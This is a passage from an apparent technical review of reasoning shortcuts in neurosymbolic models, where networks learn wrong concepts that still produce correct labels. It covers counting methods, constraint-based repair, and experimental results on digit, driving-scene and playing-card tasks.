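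They then reduced the training set to a single example. Six orders and four readings per bit give 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. Half of them, 192, give the right parity. For AND, 48 candidates fit if the example's label is 1, because all three predicted bits must then be 1, and the other 336 fit if the label is 0.

The next table compares the two rules under four kinds of extractor. The counts assume that training covers every state, and they include the intended assignment. The figures 65,536, 24 and 6 are published, and the others follow from the same reasoning.

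| What the extractor can do | Parity | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Map any state to any state | 65,536 | 823,543 |
| Read each bit separately, but report the bits in any order | 24 | 6 |
| Use a separate network for each bit, in a fixed order | 4 | 1 |
| Use the same network for every bit, in a fixed order | 1 | 1 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that parity is more ambiguous than AND because of the symmetries of XOR. This holds when the extractor reads each bit separately. For an unrestricted extractor, AND has over twelve times as many assignments that fit the labels as parity does, because seven of its eight states share the label 0. Since the ranking depends on the extractor, a count means little without a description of the extractor.

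For larger tasks, countrss can use approximate counting, which usually guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported number is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. The user chooses δ and ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, for example, a reported count of 900 would mean a true count between 600 and 1,350, with 95 per cent confidence. An ordinary solver can check whether a task has any shortcuts, without counting them, by excluding the identity and searching for one other solution.

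### Checking whether only one assignment fits

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* focuses on this yes-or-no question. Like He and Li's analysis, it assumes that the extractor has already sorted the images into groups and that only the groups' names are unknown. Most of its theory also requires every group to have a different name, which excludes concept collapse.

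Its main example has four groups of images, showing the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data pair the 0 with the 3 and the 1 with the 2, and each pair is labeled with its sum, 3. The first pair can be assigned the digits (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1), and the second pair takes the two remaining digits in either order. That makes eight valid assignments, seven of which are shortcuts.

Several of the seven result from swapping two names. The swap condition described earlier, which the paper calls the discrimination property, rules these out, but it can miss shortcuts that rename three or more groups at once. The paper's counterexample has three groups showing 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require the second and third groups' values each to be one more than the previous group's, modulo 3, so 0 follows 2. The names (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy these constraints as well as the intended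 (0, 1, 2) does, even though swapping any two of the intended names breaks a constraint.

In the four-digit example, no constraint links the two pairs, so either pair can change its order independently. Shortcuts remain even in the modulo-3 example, where the constraints link all the groups. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a unique solution.

A program can search for alternatives to the intended assignment. The paper uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers can list every solution to a set of constraints. The program first checks that the intended assignment satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and searches for others. If there are none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind considered here.

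If the search finds a shortcut, a greedy repair procedure picks a group that the shortcut misnames, adds a constraint, or pin, that fixes the group's correct name, and searches again. Each pin eliminates at least the shortcut that prompted it, so a task with s shortcuts needs at most s pins. In the four-digit example, pinning the 1 also determines the 2 and leaves two assignments (the paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix lists the two). Pinning the 0 as well leaves only the intended assignment.

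The paper tests both procedures on eight tasks based on rsbench. The four MNIST tasks use images of handwritten digits, Kandinsky uses geometric shapes, CLE4EVR uses rendered 3D objects, and SDD-OIA is a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA. The repairs in the last column allow names to repeat.

| Task | Groups to name | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if every name differs | Pins in greedy repair |
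|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

For the last four tasks, the counts come from two to eight invented examples instead of the real training data, and the Kandinsky count also uses 8 concepts instead of 18. Additional examples can only eliminate assignments, so the full datasets could admit far fewer shortcuts. The solver also stopped after 10,000 solutions, so "at least 10,000" is a minimum for the small invented training set, not for the real dataset.

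Even the small counts depend on which digits the extractor can output. The training sums in MNIST-Half are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the paper allows only the labels 0 to 4. The extractors in rsbench can choose among all ten digits, so they can read 2 as anything from 0 to 5 and still get the sums right by changing how they read 3 and 4. Five of these six readings are shortcuts, compared with two when only 0 to 4 are allowed.

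The procedure repaired six of the eight tasks, but it repaired BDD-OIA and Kandinsky only by pinning every group, which meant supplying every name. The two failures are puzzling. Each new pin goes to a group that doesn't have one, because the shortcuts that survive a pin already agree with it. Pinning all 21 groups in SDD-OIA must therefore leave only the intended assignment, yet the paper reports that 100 rounds were not enough. It relates this to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair, but that doesn't explain a failure to find any repair. The cause may lie in how the authors encoded or implemented these tasks.

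### Computational difficulty and label queries

The paper proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. We can verify a proposed shortcut quickly by testing it against each constraint, but showing that none exists can be as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. The proof converts any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one to the formula's solutions.

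The same construction shows that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Finding the smallest repair from a given list of pins is NP-hard if one entry can pin several groups at once, because the problem then includes set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. These are worst-case results. On each of the eight tasks, the solver finished its search, capped at 10,000 solutions, in about half a second or less.

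Instead of adding constraints by hand, a developer could ask a person for the correct names of a few groups. If there are r possible names, q answers can distinguish at most r^q assignments. Telling the correct assignment apart from s shortcuts therefore takes at least log_r(s + 1) questions, rounded up. Asking about every group on which the valid assignments disagree is always enough.

For the four-digit example, these limits are two and four, and two questions suffice. Once we know the first group is 0, only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain, and asking about the second group decides between them. The paper suggests asking next about the group with the most different names among the remaining assignments.

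These bounds count names for whole groups of images. In real training data, each annotation labels one image, and it determines the group's name only if the extractor treats all images in the group alike.

### Why a count is not a probability

An unrestricted extractor can fit two-bit XOR in 16 ways, but a trained network would have a 1 in 16 chance of learning the right concepts only if training were equally likely to produce each of the 16 assignments. But gradient descent starts from particular weights and changes them step by step, so the result also depends on the architecture, the starting weights and which images look alike.

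In digit addition, models learn the right concepts far more often than the uniform assumption predicts. With all 100 pairs in training, the closed form gives about 4.7 × 10^78 assignments for an unrestricted extractor. If training picked one at random, no feasible number of runs would produce the right one. Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that, without a factorised extractor, about 3 per cent of DeepProbLog models learned the right concepts, as did 17 per cent of models trained with Semantic Loss, a method that penalises violations of the rule.

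A count can also change without affecting training. In the two-sum example, including the six digits that never occur raises the number of assignments from 60 to 60 million. The images, labels and loss stay the same, so the chance of reading the four training digits correctly doesn't change.

Symmetry sometimes justifies equal odds. When one network reads both bits in two-bit XOR, only the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1 fit the labels. Swapping 0 and 1 in both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, and a randomly initialised output layer is not biased towards either value, so successful training should reach each reading about half the time. Training can therefore learn a shortcut in half of all runs even when the task admits only one.

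A count of zero is more informative than a positive count, because it rules out every deterministic shortcut for the stated extractor and training support. The size of a positive count doesn't measure the failure rate. In the parity task, for instance, reconstruction reduces the count from 65,536 to 576, but this doesn't mean that it makes failure about a hundred times less likely.

### What share of rules admits shortcuts

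None of the counts above comes from a representative sample of rules, so they can't show how common shortcuts are in general. Bortolotti and colleagues chose the rsbench tasks for their shortcuts. The suite can also generate random logical formulas, which would be a starting point for a broader survey.

For very small rules, we can calculate the share directly. Two bits have four possible states, so there are 16 possible rules that assign each state a label of 0 or 1. The figures below are our own calculations and assume that all four states occur in training.

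With an unrestricted extractor, all 16 rules admit shortcuts because there are more states than labels. All 16 also admit them if the extractor reads the bits separately but can swap their positions. With a separate network for each fixed position, only eight rules admit shortcuts: the two constant rules, the four that ignore one bit, and XOR and its negation. With one network for both positions, only four do: the two constant rules, XOR and its negation.

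The calculation for a single shared network extends to any number of bits. Apart from constant readings, which fit only constant rules, the only wrong reading that can fit the labels reverses every bit. It fits if the rule gives each state the same label as its opposite, as with 001 and 110. With k bits there are 2^(k−1) such pairs, and a random rule gives both states in a pair the same label half the time. The share of rules with shortcuts is therefore 1 in 4 for two bits, 1 in 16 for three and 1 in 256 for four.

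Rules that people write have symmetries more often than random tables of labels do. "Stop if there is any hazard" treats all hazards alike, and addition gives the same result in either order. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to such symmetries, so shortcuts may be much more common among realistic rules than among random ones.

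## How often trained models learn shortcuts when the rule is given

Researchers can't tell from the number of shortcuts which assignment a network will learn, so they train a model on inputs and labels with a fixed rule, then compare its predicted concepts with annotations withheld from training. Nearly every run ended in a shortcut on several small tasks, but nearly all runs learned the right concepts on some very similar ones.

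Most of these experiments report F1 scores. The F1 score for the digit 4, for example, combines the share of predicted 4s that are correct with the share of true 4s that the model finds. The average over all digits runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. A high label score with a low concept score indicates a shortcut. If the label score is also low, the model hasn't fitted its labels, and the concepts may be wrong just because training failed.

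### How to measure concept collapse

Bortolotti and colleagues also report a score for concept collapse, or merged concept states:

collapse = 1 − p/m.

Here p is the number of distinct states the model predicts on the test set, and m is the number of distinct states that occur there as either true states or predictions. In the driving table, the merging extractor predicts only two of the four states, "neither" and "red light only", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

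The swapping extractor predicts all four states, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect extractor. The formula measures how many states a model predicts but not whether it predicts them correctly, so it does not detect any shortcut that only swaps names.

The collapse score can also understate merging, because a state counts as used even if the model predicts it only once. A digit reader that labels almost everything a 3, but outputs each of the other digits once by accident, has a collapse of 0. The score also depends on which states the model merges into. If it merges four true states into two of those four, the collapse is 0.5. If it merges them into two states that are absent from the test data, m rises to 6 and the collapse to 0.67, although the model has lost no more information.

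### Training data that cover every state

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks from different random starting points until they had 30 models of each kind with a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then counted how many of these well-fitted models had learned a shortcut.

One task was three-bit parity, in which the network received the bits directly instead of as images. The other was digit addition, with 42,000 training examples covering all 100 pairs of digits. The table gives the percentage of models that learned a shortcut, including the addition results mentioned earlier.

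| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits processed together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition, both digits processed together | 96.7 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Either task, factorised extractor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exactly 30 models cannot give a figure of 82.9 per cent, but 29 out of 35 would. The zeros in the last row match the earlier count of zero shortcuts for a single shared network with complete data.

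Bortolotti and colleagues tested an extractor between these two extremes on four-bit parity. The inputs were images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and a separate network read each position. Over five runs, DeepProbLog got 99 per cent of the labels right but only 51 per cent of the bits, with a standard deviation of 6 points. They take this as a sign that training is as likely to produce the reversed reading as the correct one.

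Given the small spread, all five runs almost certainly reversed exactly two of the four bits, so none of them learned the intended concepts. As in three-bit parity, a wrong reading fits the labels only if it reverses an even number of bits, so a run's concept accuracy is close to 100, 50 or 0 per cent. If some runs had been entirely right and others entirely reversed, the standard deviation would have been much larger than 6 points. It isn't surprising that every run reversed two bits, since six of the eight assignments that fit the labels do so.

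### Training data with missing pairs

A factorised extractor, which uses one network to read each digit separately, is no longer enough to prevent shortcuts when training leaves out many pairs of digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition, training includes only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd digits. Marconato and colleagues trained each method ten times on 6,720 examples, always with a factorised extractor.

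| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.981 | 0.003 |

The models read almost no digit correctly. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits. The next table shows one way to do this that gets every training sum right while misreading every digit.

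| Sum | Even digits | Odd digits | Both read as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 + 6 | 5 + 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 10 | 2 + 8 | 7 + 3 | 5 + 5 |
| 10 | 4 + 6 | 9 + 1 | 7 + 3 |
| 12 | 4 + 8 | 9 + 3 | 7 + 5 |

Of the 36 readings that fit the training sums, only this one and a similar one with 2, 4 and 6 use three digits. Training does not seem to produce all 36 equally often, since two methods with different loss functions both arrived at a three-digit solution.

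In this implementation of Semantic Loss, an extra trained layer computes the label from the concept scores, and the rule serves only as a penalty during training. The label can therefore be right even when the two predicted digits don't add up to it.

Marconato and colleagues also tried two additions to the loss that need no annotations. One required the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts and left concept F1 at 0.001 or below for all three methods. The other, an entropy penalty, encouraged the model to use all ten digits about equally often. It raised DeepProbLog's label F1 to 0.98, but concept F1 was still 0.001. For Logic Tensor Networks, it raised concept F1 to 0.54 and lowered label F1 to 0.82.

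An even smaller task used only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With the sum as the label, the only shortcut is to read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Concept F1 was 0.00 for all three methods over ten runs, so apparently no run learned the correct reading, even though only one other reading fits the sums. But only Semantic Loss got nearly all the sums right. The other two methods had label scores of 0.67 and 0.68, close to what a model would score with two of the three sums correct.

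When the label was the product, all three methods scored at least 0.98 on labels. The products don't determine how to read 2, because 2 only ever occurs with 0. A model can also swap 1 and 3 and still get the products right. Logic Tensor Networks always misread the 2 but read the other digits correctly. DeepProbLog's best run read only the 0 correctly. When models had to predict both the sum and the product, which leaves no shortcut, concept F1 was at least 0.98 for every method.

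### Five kinds of model on rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues compared a wider range of models on MNAdd-EvenOdd, their name for the even-and-odd addition task, and on Kand-Logic. A Kand-Logic example has three pictures, each with three coloured shapes. The label is "yes" if the pictures follow the same pattern of colours or shapes, for instance if each has exactly two shapes of the same colour.

DeepProbLog applies the given rule using probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks apply it using degrees of truth. The other three models are not given the rule. The CBM learns a linear layer from concepts to labels, and an ordinary neural network predicts the label directly from the image. The CLIP model is a small network trained on image features from CLIP, which was pre-trained to match images with captions.

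Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks were trained on labels alone with a fixed rule. The CBM also received concept annotations for a few examples, 100 in the addition task and 20 in Kand-Logic. For the ordinary network and the CLIP model, Bortolotti and colleagues inferred concepts after training with TCAV, a method that trains linear classifiers on a network's internal activations. They warn that TCAV can miss concepts the network represents.

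Each figure below is the average of ten runs.

| Model | Addition: label F1 | Addition: concept F1 | Addition: collapse | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| CBM | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
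| CLIP model | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog shows the clearest shortcut in the table. On the addition task, it got nearly all labels right and nearly all digits wrong. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70, which corresponds to using three of the ten digits, as in the 2023 experiment. But their label score was only 0.66, so these runs had not fully fitted the sums.

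It is also unclear which shortcuts the addition models could represent. The paper describes DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks as processing each digit individually, but its list of layers shows a network that takes the whole two-digit image. Such a network can represent many more shortcuts.

In Kand-Logic, the rule depends only on whether objects match. Exchanging red and blue everywhere leaves every label unchanged, and so does reporting colours as shapes and shapes as colours. With three colours and three shapes, there are 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 such relabellings, one of which is correct. All the models except the CBM have concept scores between 0.25 and 0.35, which is about the third of values that a random relabelling would get right on average.

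A model can avoid collapse and still learn the concepts badly. On this task, Logic Tensor Networks used every combination of colour and shape, so their collapse was 0.00, but their concept F1 was only 0.35. The CBM predicted concepts best but labels worst. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the poor label predictions to its linear layer, which cannot express such a complicated rule.

Another task was to determine whether one equation between handwritten digits was a correct addition and whether another was a correct multiplication. Over five runs, DeepProbLog got 80 per cent of the answers right but identified only 11 per cent of the digits correctly. Its concept F1 was 0.03, close to the 0.02 of a model that labels every digit the same. Yet its reported collapse was only 0.01. A few stray predictions could explain the discrepancy.

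### Driving scenes

BDD-OIA consists of dashcam frames labelled with four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Annotators also marked 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a green light, an obstacle or a solid line on the left. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog ten times on the action labels of about 16,000 frames. An object detector pretrained on road scenes first processed the images, and one network then predicted all 21 concepts together.

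With training on labels alone, label F1 averaged 0.71 and concept F1 averaged 0.39. An extractor trained on all the concept annotations had a concept F1 of only 0.60, so the gap of about 0.2 between the two concept scores is a more reasonable estimate of the loss from label-only training than the distance from a perfect 1. An entropy penalty narrowed this gap by raising concept F1 to 0.48, with label F1 at 0.72.

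Marconato and colleagues compared the true and predicted concept states separately for each action to find out which concepts the models confused. For some actions, the model predicted the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene, and that combination gave the right action. A driver who asked why the car had stopped would then get the same explanation every time.

In the standard example for this dataset, a model confuses pedestrians with red lights, which the rule allows. The published comparison covers whole concept states, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

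SDD-OIA, the synthetic counterpart, has 6,820 rendered training scenes and almost the same rule. Over ten runs, Bortolotti and colleagues found a label F1 of 0.80 and a concept F1 of 0.49 for DeepProbLog, and 0.82 and 0.46 for Logic Tensor Networks. Collapse was above 0.8 for both, so the models also merge concepts heavily when the images come from a generator with exact annotations.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, report that existing predictors tend to assign high confidence to one concept state, often a wrong one. Dividing the probability among all the states that fit the label would at least warn the user that the chosen state may be wrong.

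### Playing cards with shared values

The experiments so far mostly use tasks that admit shortcuts, without comparing them to closely matched tasks that rule shortcuts out. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (Rader and Russo, 2026) provides a matched pair, with one task of each kind. NeurASP combines a neural network with a program written in answer set programming. For each label, it lists all the concept states that give that label under the program's rules, then trains the network to make those states more probable.

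The network sees photographs of playing cards and has to recognise which of the 52 cards each one shows. Training supplies only the total value of two, three or four cards. In both tasks, ranks count from 2 to 14, with the ace highest. The tasks differ in how suit affects the value:

- In Card sum, the suits add 0, 13, 26 or 39 to the rank, so every card has a different value between 2 and 53.
- In Card prodsum, the suits multiply the rank by 1, 2, 3 or 4, so different cards can have the same value. The queen of diamonds, the six of clubs, the four of spades and the three of hearts are all worth 12.

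The images, network and training settings were the same. Each row shows the average of five runs, with accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Cards per example | Average number of combinations that fit a label | Label accuracy | Card accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sum | 2 | 27 | 97 | 98 |
| Card sum | 3 | 950 | 83 | 94 |
| Card sum | 4 | 40,130 | 60 | 86 |
| Card prodsum | 2 | 28 | 98 | 67 |
| Card prodsum | 3 | 1,048 | 90 | 66 |
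| Card prodsum | 4 | 58,580 | 74 | 58 |

With two cards, label accuracy was almost identical in the two tasks, but card accuracy fell from 98 per cent in Card sum to 67 per cent in Card prodsum, where cards can share a value. The difference depends on whether a wrong reading can fit every example at once, not on how many combinations fit a label, which was 27 in one task and 28 in the other. In Card sum, a network that mistakes one card for another gets its value wrong, and other examples with the same card expose the error. In Card prodsum, it can swap the queen of diamonds and the six of clubs in every example without changing any total.

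Another of Rader and Russo's tasks supports this explanation. The network takes five handwritten digits as input and predicts whether a given number is among them. On average, 50,000 digit combinations fit each label, but the network still classified 96 per cent of the digits correctly.

We can predict the card accuracy in Card prodsum quite well from the rule alone. The 52 cards have only 34 different values. If the network learns every value correctly but picks arbitrarily among cards of equal value, it will on average name one card per value correctly, which is 34 out of 52, or 65 per cent. The observed accuracies were 67 per cent with two cards and 66 per cent with three.

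Comparing the two accuracies also separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. In Card sum with three cards, the network recognised 94 per cent of individual cards. If errors are independent, it should recognise all three in about 0.94³ = 83 per cent of examples, which matches the label accuracy. In Card prodsum with two cards, the same calculation gives 0.67² = 45 per cent, but label accuracy was 98 per cent. Most of the wrong cards must therefore have had the right value or at least given the right total. Card sum with four cards has a different problem, low label accuracy, which Rader and Russo attribute to the many combinations that fit each example and can trap training in a poor solution.

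The five two-card runs in Card prodsum all reached about the same label accuracy, but their card accuracies differed. Rader and Russo found that each run confused different cards and merged a different number of them. They call the differences in accuracy vast, but the standard deviation on the test set was only 4.5 points, so the best and worst runs can't have been more than about 14 points apart. If the network gave every card a different name but shuffled the names within each group of equals, we would expect a standard deviation of about 7 points. If it always merged a whole group into one of its members, the accuracy would be 65 per cent in every run. The observed standard deviation lies between those two cases, which fits a mixture of swapping and merging.

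### What the rates say about practice

These results show that trained models often learn shortcuts when the task permits them. But researchers chose many of the tasks, including those in rsbench, because they permit shortcuts, so the results don't give a general failure rate. The rate could be very different on tasks chosen for other reasons.

The number of runs also limits the precision for each task. If all five runs of an experiment learn a shortcut, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This lower limit rises to 74 per cent if all ten of ten runs learn a shortcut, and to 90 per cent if all 30 of 30 do. Repeated runs vary only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights, so they measure how reliably one method fails on one task, but not how many other tasks would cause the same failure.

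The way researchers choose settings may also affect how often models learn shortcuts. In these experiments, they generally picked learning rates and other settings by label score on a validation set. This is realistic, because a developer without concept annotations has little else to measure, but it favors a setting that produces slightly better labels over one that produces better concepts.

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview cites neuro-symbolic papers from 2018, 2020 and 2021 in which shortcuts appeared, and later evidence from various tasks, including autonomous driving. The problem is therefore not limited to one method or research group. Neither this evidence nor the experiments described here show how often deployed systems learn shortcuts. BDD-OIA comes closest because it uses real road scenes, but its models ran only on a benchmark whose concepts people had already annotated.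 Measuring the rate in a deployed system would require annotating concepts in a sample of its inputs.

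## Shortcuts when the model also learns the rule

Most of the models in those experiments had a fixed rule, so a wrong concept could remain after training only if the rule still produced correct labels from it. A typical CBM learns its rule along with its concepts, so the rule can adapt to the extractor's errors. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case in 2025 and tested six kinds of model.

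### Renamed concepts

When a CBM trains on labels alone, nothing ties its outputs to particular concepts. The extractor might have ten outputs for a digit, numbered 0 to 9, but output 3 need not stand for the digit 3. One CBM that Bortolotti and colleagues trained to add two digits learned a rule table that gave 8 for the outputs (0, 0) and 0 for the outputs (7, 7). The model used output 0 for the digit 4 and output 7 for the digit 0, so these entries meant 4 + 4 = 8 and 0 + 0 = 0. Renaming the outputs to match their digits turned the whole table into ordinary addition.

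Bortolotti and colleagues say that such a model has the intended semantics. For every concept state, including unseen ones, its concept assignment α and its learned rule β must satisfy

α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here β* is the true rule, π reorders the concepts, and ψ renames each concept's values one to one. The first equation allows the extractor to output the right concepts in a different order or with renamed values. The second requires the learned rule to undo these changes and then apply the true rule, so the model gives the correct label on every state.

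A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair (α, β) that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training data but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts may be wrong while the rule is right, as in the driving task. The concepts may instead all be correct while the rule gives wrong labels on unseen states, or both may be wrong.

### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

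Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support } − C, summed over all pairs (α, β).

The fixed-rule formula sums over assignments alone and subtracts 1 for the identity. Here, C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics:

C = ∏ m(s)! × ∏ |Gᵢ|!

|Gᵢ| is the number of values that concept i can take, and |Gᵢ|! is the number of ways to rename them. m(s) is the number of concepts with s values, and the first product runs over the different values of s, because only concepts with equally many values can trade places. For two digits, C is 2! × 10! × 10!, or about 26 trillion. If one network reads both digits in a fixed order, it must rename both in the same way, so only 10! = 3,628,800 of these pairs are possible.

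Without this subtraction, almost every task would seem to have shortcuts. A renamed model gives the same labels as the original on every state, and a user can reverse the renaming, so the renaming does no harm.

In two-bit XOR, with an unrestricted extractor and all four states in training, 168 pairs of extractor and rule fit the labels. Eight of them have the intended semantics, because the bits can be in either order and each bit's values can be named in two ways. The other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

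If one network reads both bits in a fixed order, the only pairs of reading and rule that fit are the correct reading with XOR and the reading that swaps 0 and 1, also with XOR. Both pairs have the intended semantics, so there are no joint shortcuts. The fixed-rule count was 1 because swapping 0 and 1 is a mistake when the concepts are named, but it only changes the labels when they are unnamed.

Digit addition has no shortcuts under either count when the same network reads both digits and training covers all pairs. This also holds for smaller ranges of digits. Two copies of a digit a add up to 2a, which differs for every digit, so the extractor can't merge any two digits. Each one-to-one reading then determines every entry in the rule table.

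MNIST-SumParity, the task of predicting only whether the sum is odd, is much more ambiguous. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the task's shortcuts for reduced sets of digits, using approximate counting for the harder cases.

| Digits in the task | Shortcuts with a fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
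| 0 to 4 | 370 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 1,400 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 0 to 6 | 25,600 | 8.08 × 10¹⁵ | 261,000 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4.21 million |

We can reproduce the first row if one network reads both digits but may report them in either order. The rule is a table with nine entries, one for each pair of outputs. Six readings keep 0, 1 and 2 distinct, and each determines all nine entries. Another six merge 0 with 2 and use only four entries, so the other five can be labeled in any of 2⁵ = 32 ways. This gives 6 + 6 × 32 = 198 pairs of a reading and a rule, or 396 with both orders. Subtracting the 12 harmless ones leaves 384.

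Most of the huge numbers in the third column therefore come from table entries that the model never uses. In the last column, two rules count as one if they agree on every entry the model uses. With eight digits, learning the rule then multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 instead of two quadrillion.

### When labels identify both parts

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model has the intended semantics if it meets these conditions:

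- The input determines the concept state, and the concept state determines the label.
- The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts.
- The inference layer satisfies extremality, so that mixing states with different labels makes the model less confident.
- The model reaches the maximum likelihood.

The proof resembles the one for a fixed rule. Extremality excludes mixtures, so only deterministic pairs remain. None of these is a shortcut, so they are all harmless renamings.

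The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose one concept state never occurs in training and the rule can be any table. Pairing the correct extractor with a rule that is wrong only about the missing state's label fits all the training labels but lacks the intended semantics, so the task has a joint shortcut. The theorem therefore can't guarantee anything about unseen states unless something restricts the rule. A fixed rule avoids this problem because it already assigns a label to every state.

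DeepProbLog and similar systems always satisfy extremality. A CBM with arbitrary weights may not, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it does if its weights favour one label strongly enough for every concept state. In a well-trained CBM on digit addition, they found that extremality held for 95 per cent of the pairs of concept states with different labels, and the violations were at most 0.0014. CBMs also have difficulty with the last condition. They can approach the maximum likelihood but not reach it, because their final layer never gives a label a probability of exactly 1.

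### Results with complete data

All six kinds of model trained on labels alone, and each used one network to read every digit separately. DeepProbLog received the true rule, and the other five had to learn theirs:

- The CBM learns a weight for each combination of two predicted digits.
- Deep Symbolic Learning learns a truth table and applies it with fuzzy logic.
- DPL* is a variant of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilities.
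- bears* combines one learned rule with several extractors, whose disagreement can show which concepts are uncertain.
- A self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes new concept weights for each input and also has to reconstruct the input.

To score unnamed concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues first matched the model's concept outputs to the true digits. They then used this matching to translate the true digits into the model's concepts, fed those into the learned rule, and scored the labels it produced. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. The training data covered all 100 digit pairs.

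| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given | 0.36 |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
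| bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

On addition, which has no joint shortcuts, the CBM and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered both the digits and the rule almost perfectly. On parity, every model scored at least 0.90 on labels but no higher than 0.49 on concepts.

The CBM's good result on addition depended on a small entropy penalty in its loss. Without it, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. The task has no deterministic shortcuts that could explain these drops. The model may have learned a rule that uses fractional concept values, which the theorem excludes only for models that satisfy extremality.

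### Why models merge digits

A collapse of 0.80 means that a model used only two of its ten outputs. On parity, Deep Symbolic Learning and DPL* both averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so all ten of their runs apparently reduced the digits to "even" and "odd".

A two-output solution would be very unlikely if training picked a solution at random. A reading can fit the parity labels as long as it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same output. By our calculation, about 834 million readings meet this condition, and only 90 of them use just two outputs. If we count each pairing of a reading with a rule table as a separate solution, the two-output share rises, but only to about 8 per cent. It rises because two-output readings use only 4 of the table's 100 entries, so the other 96 can take any value.

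Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when complex ones fit equally well. For parity, 2 and 4 are interchangeable in every example, so separating them never improves label predictions. A network that merges them only has to sort images into two groups and learn four rule entries. On addition, 2 and 4 give different sums, so the network has to separate them to predict the labels. Average collapse on addition was at most 0.01 for all six models.

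DeepProbLog merged fewer digits on parity, with a collapse of 0.36. Its rule was already complete, so merging digits couldn't simplify it. Differences in training may also have contributed to the lower collapse.

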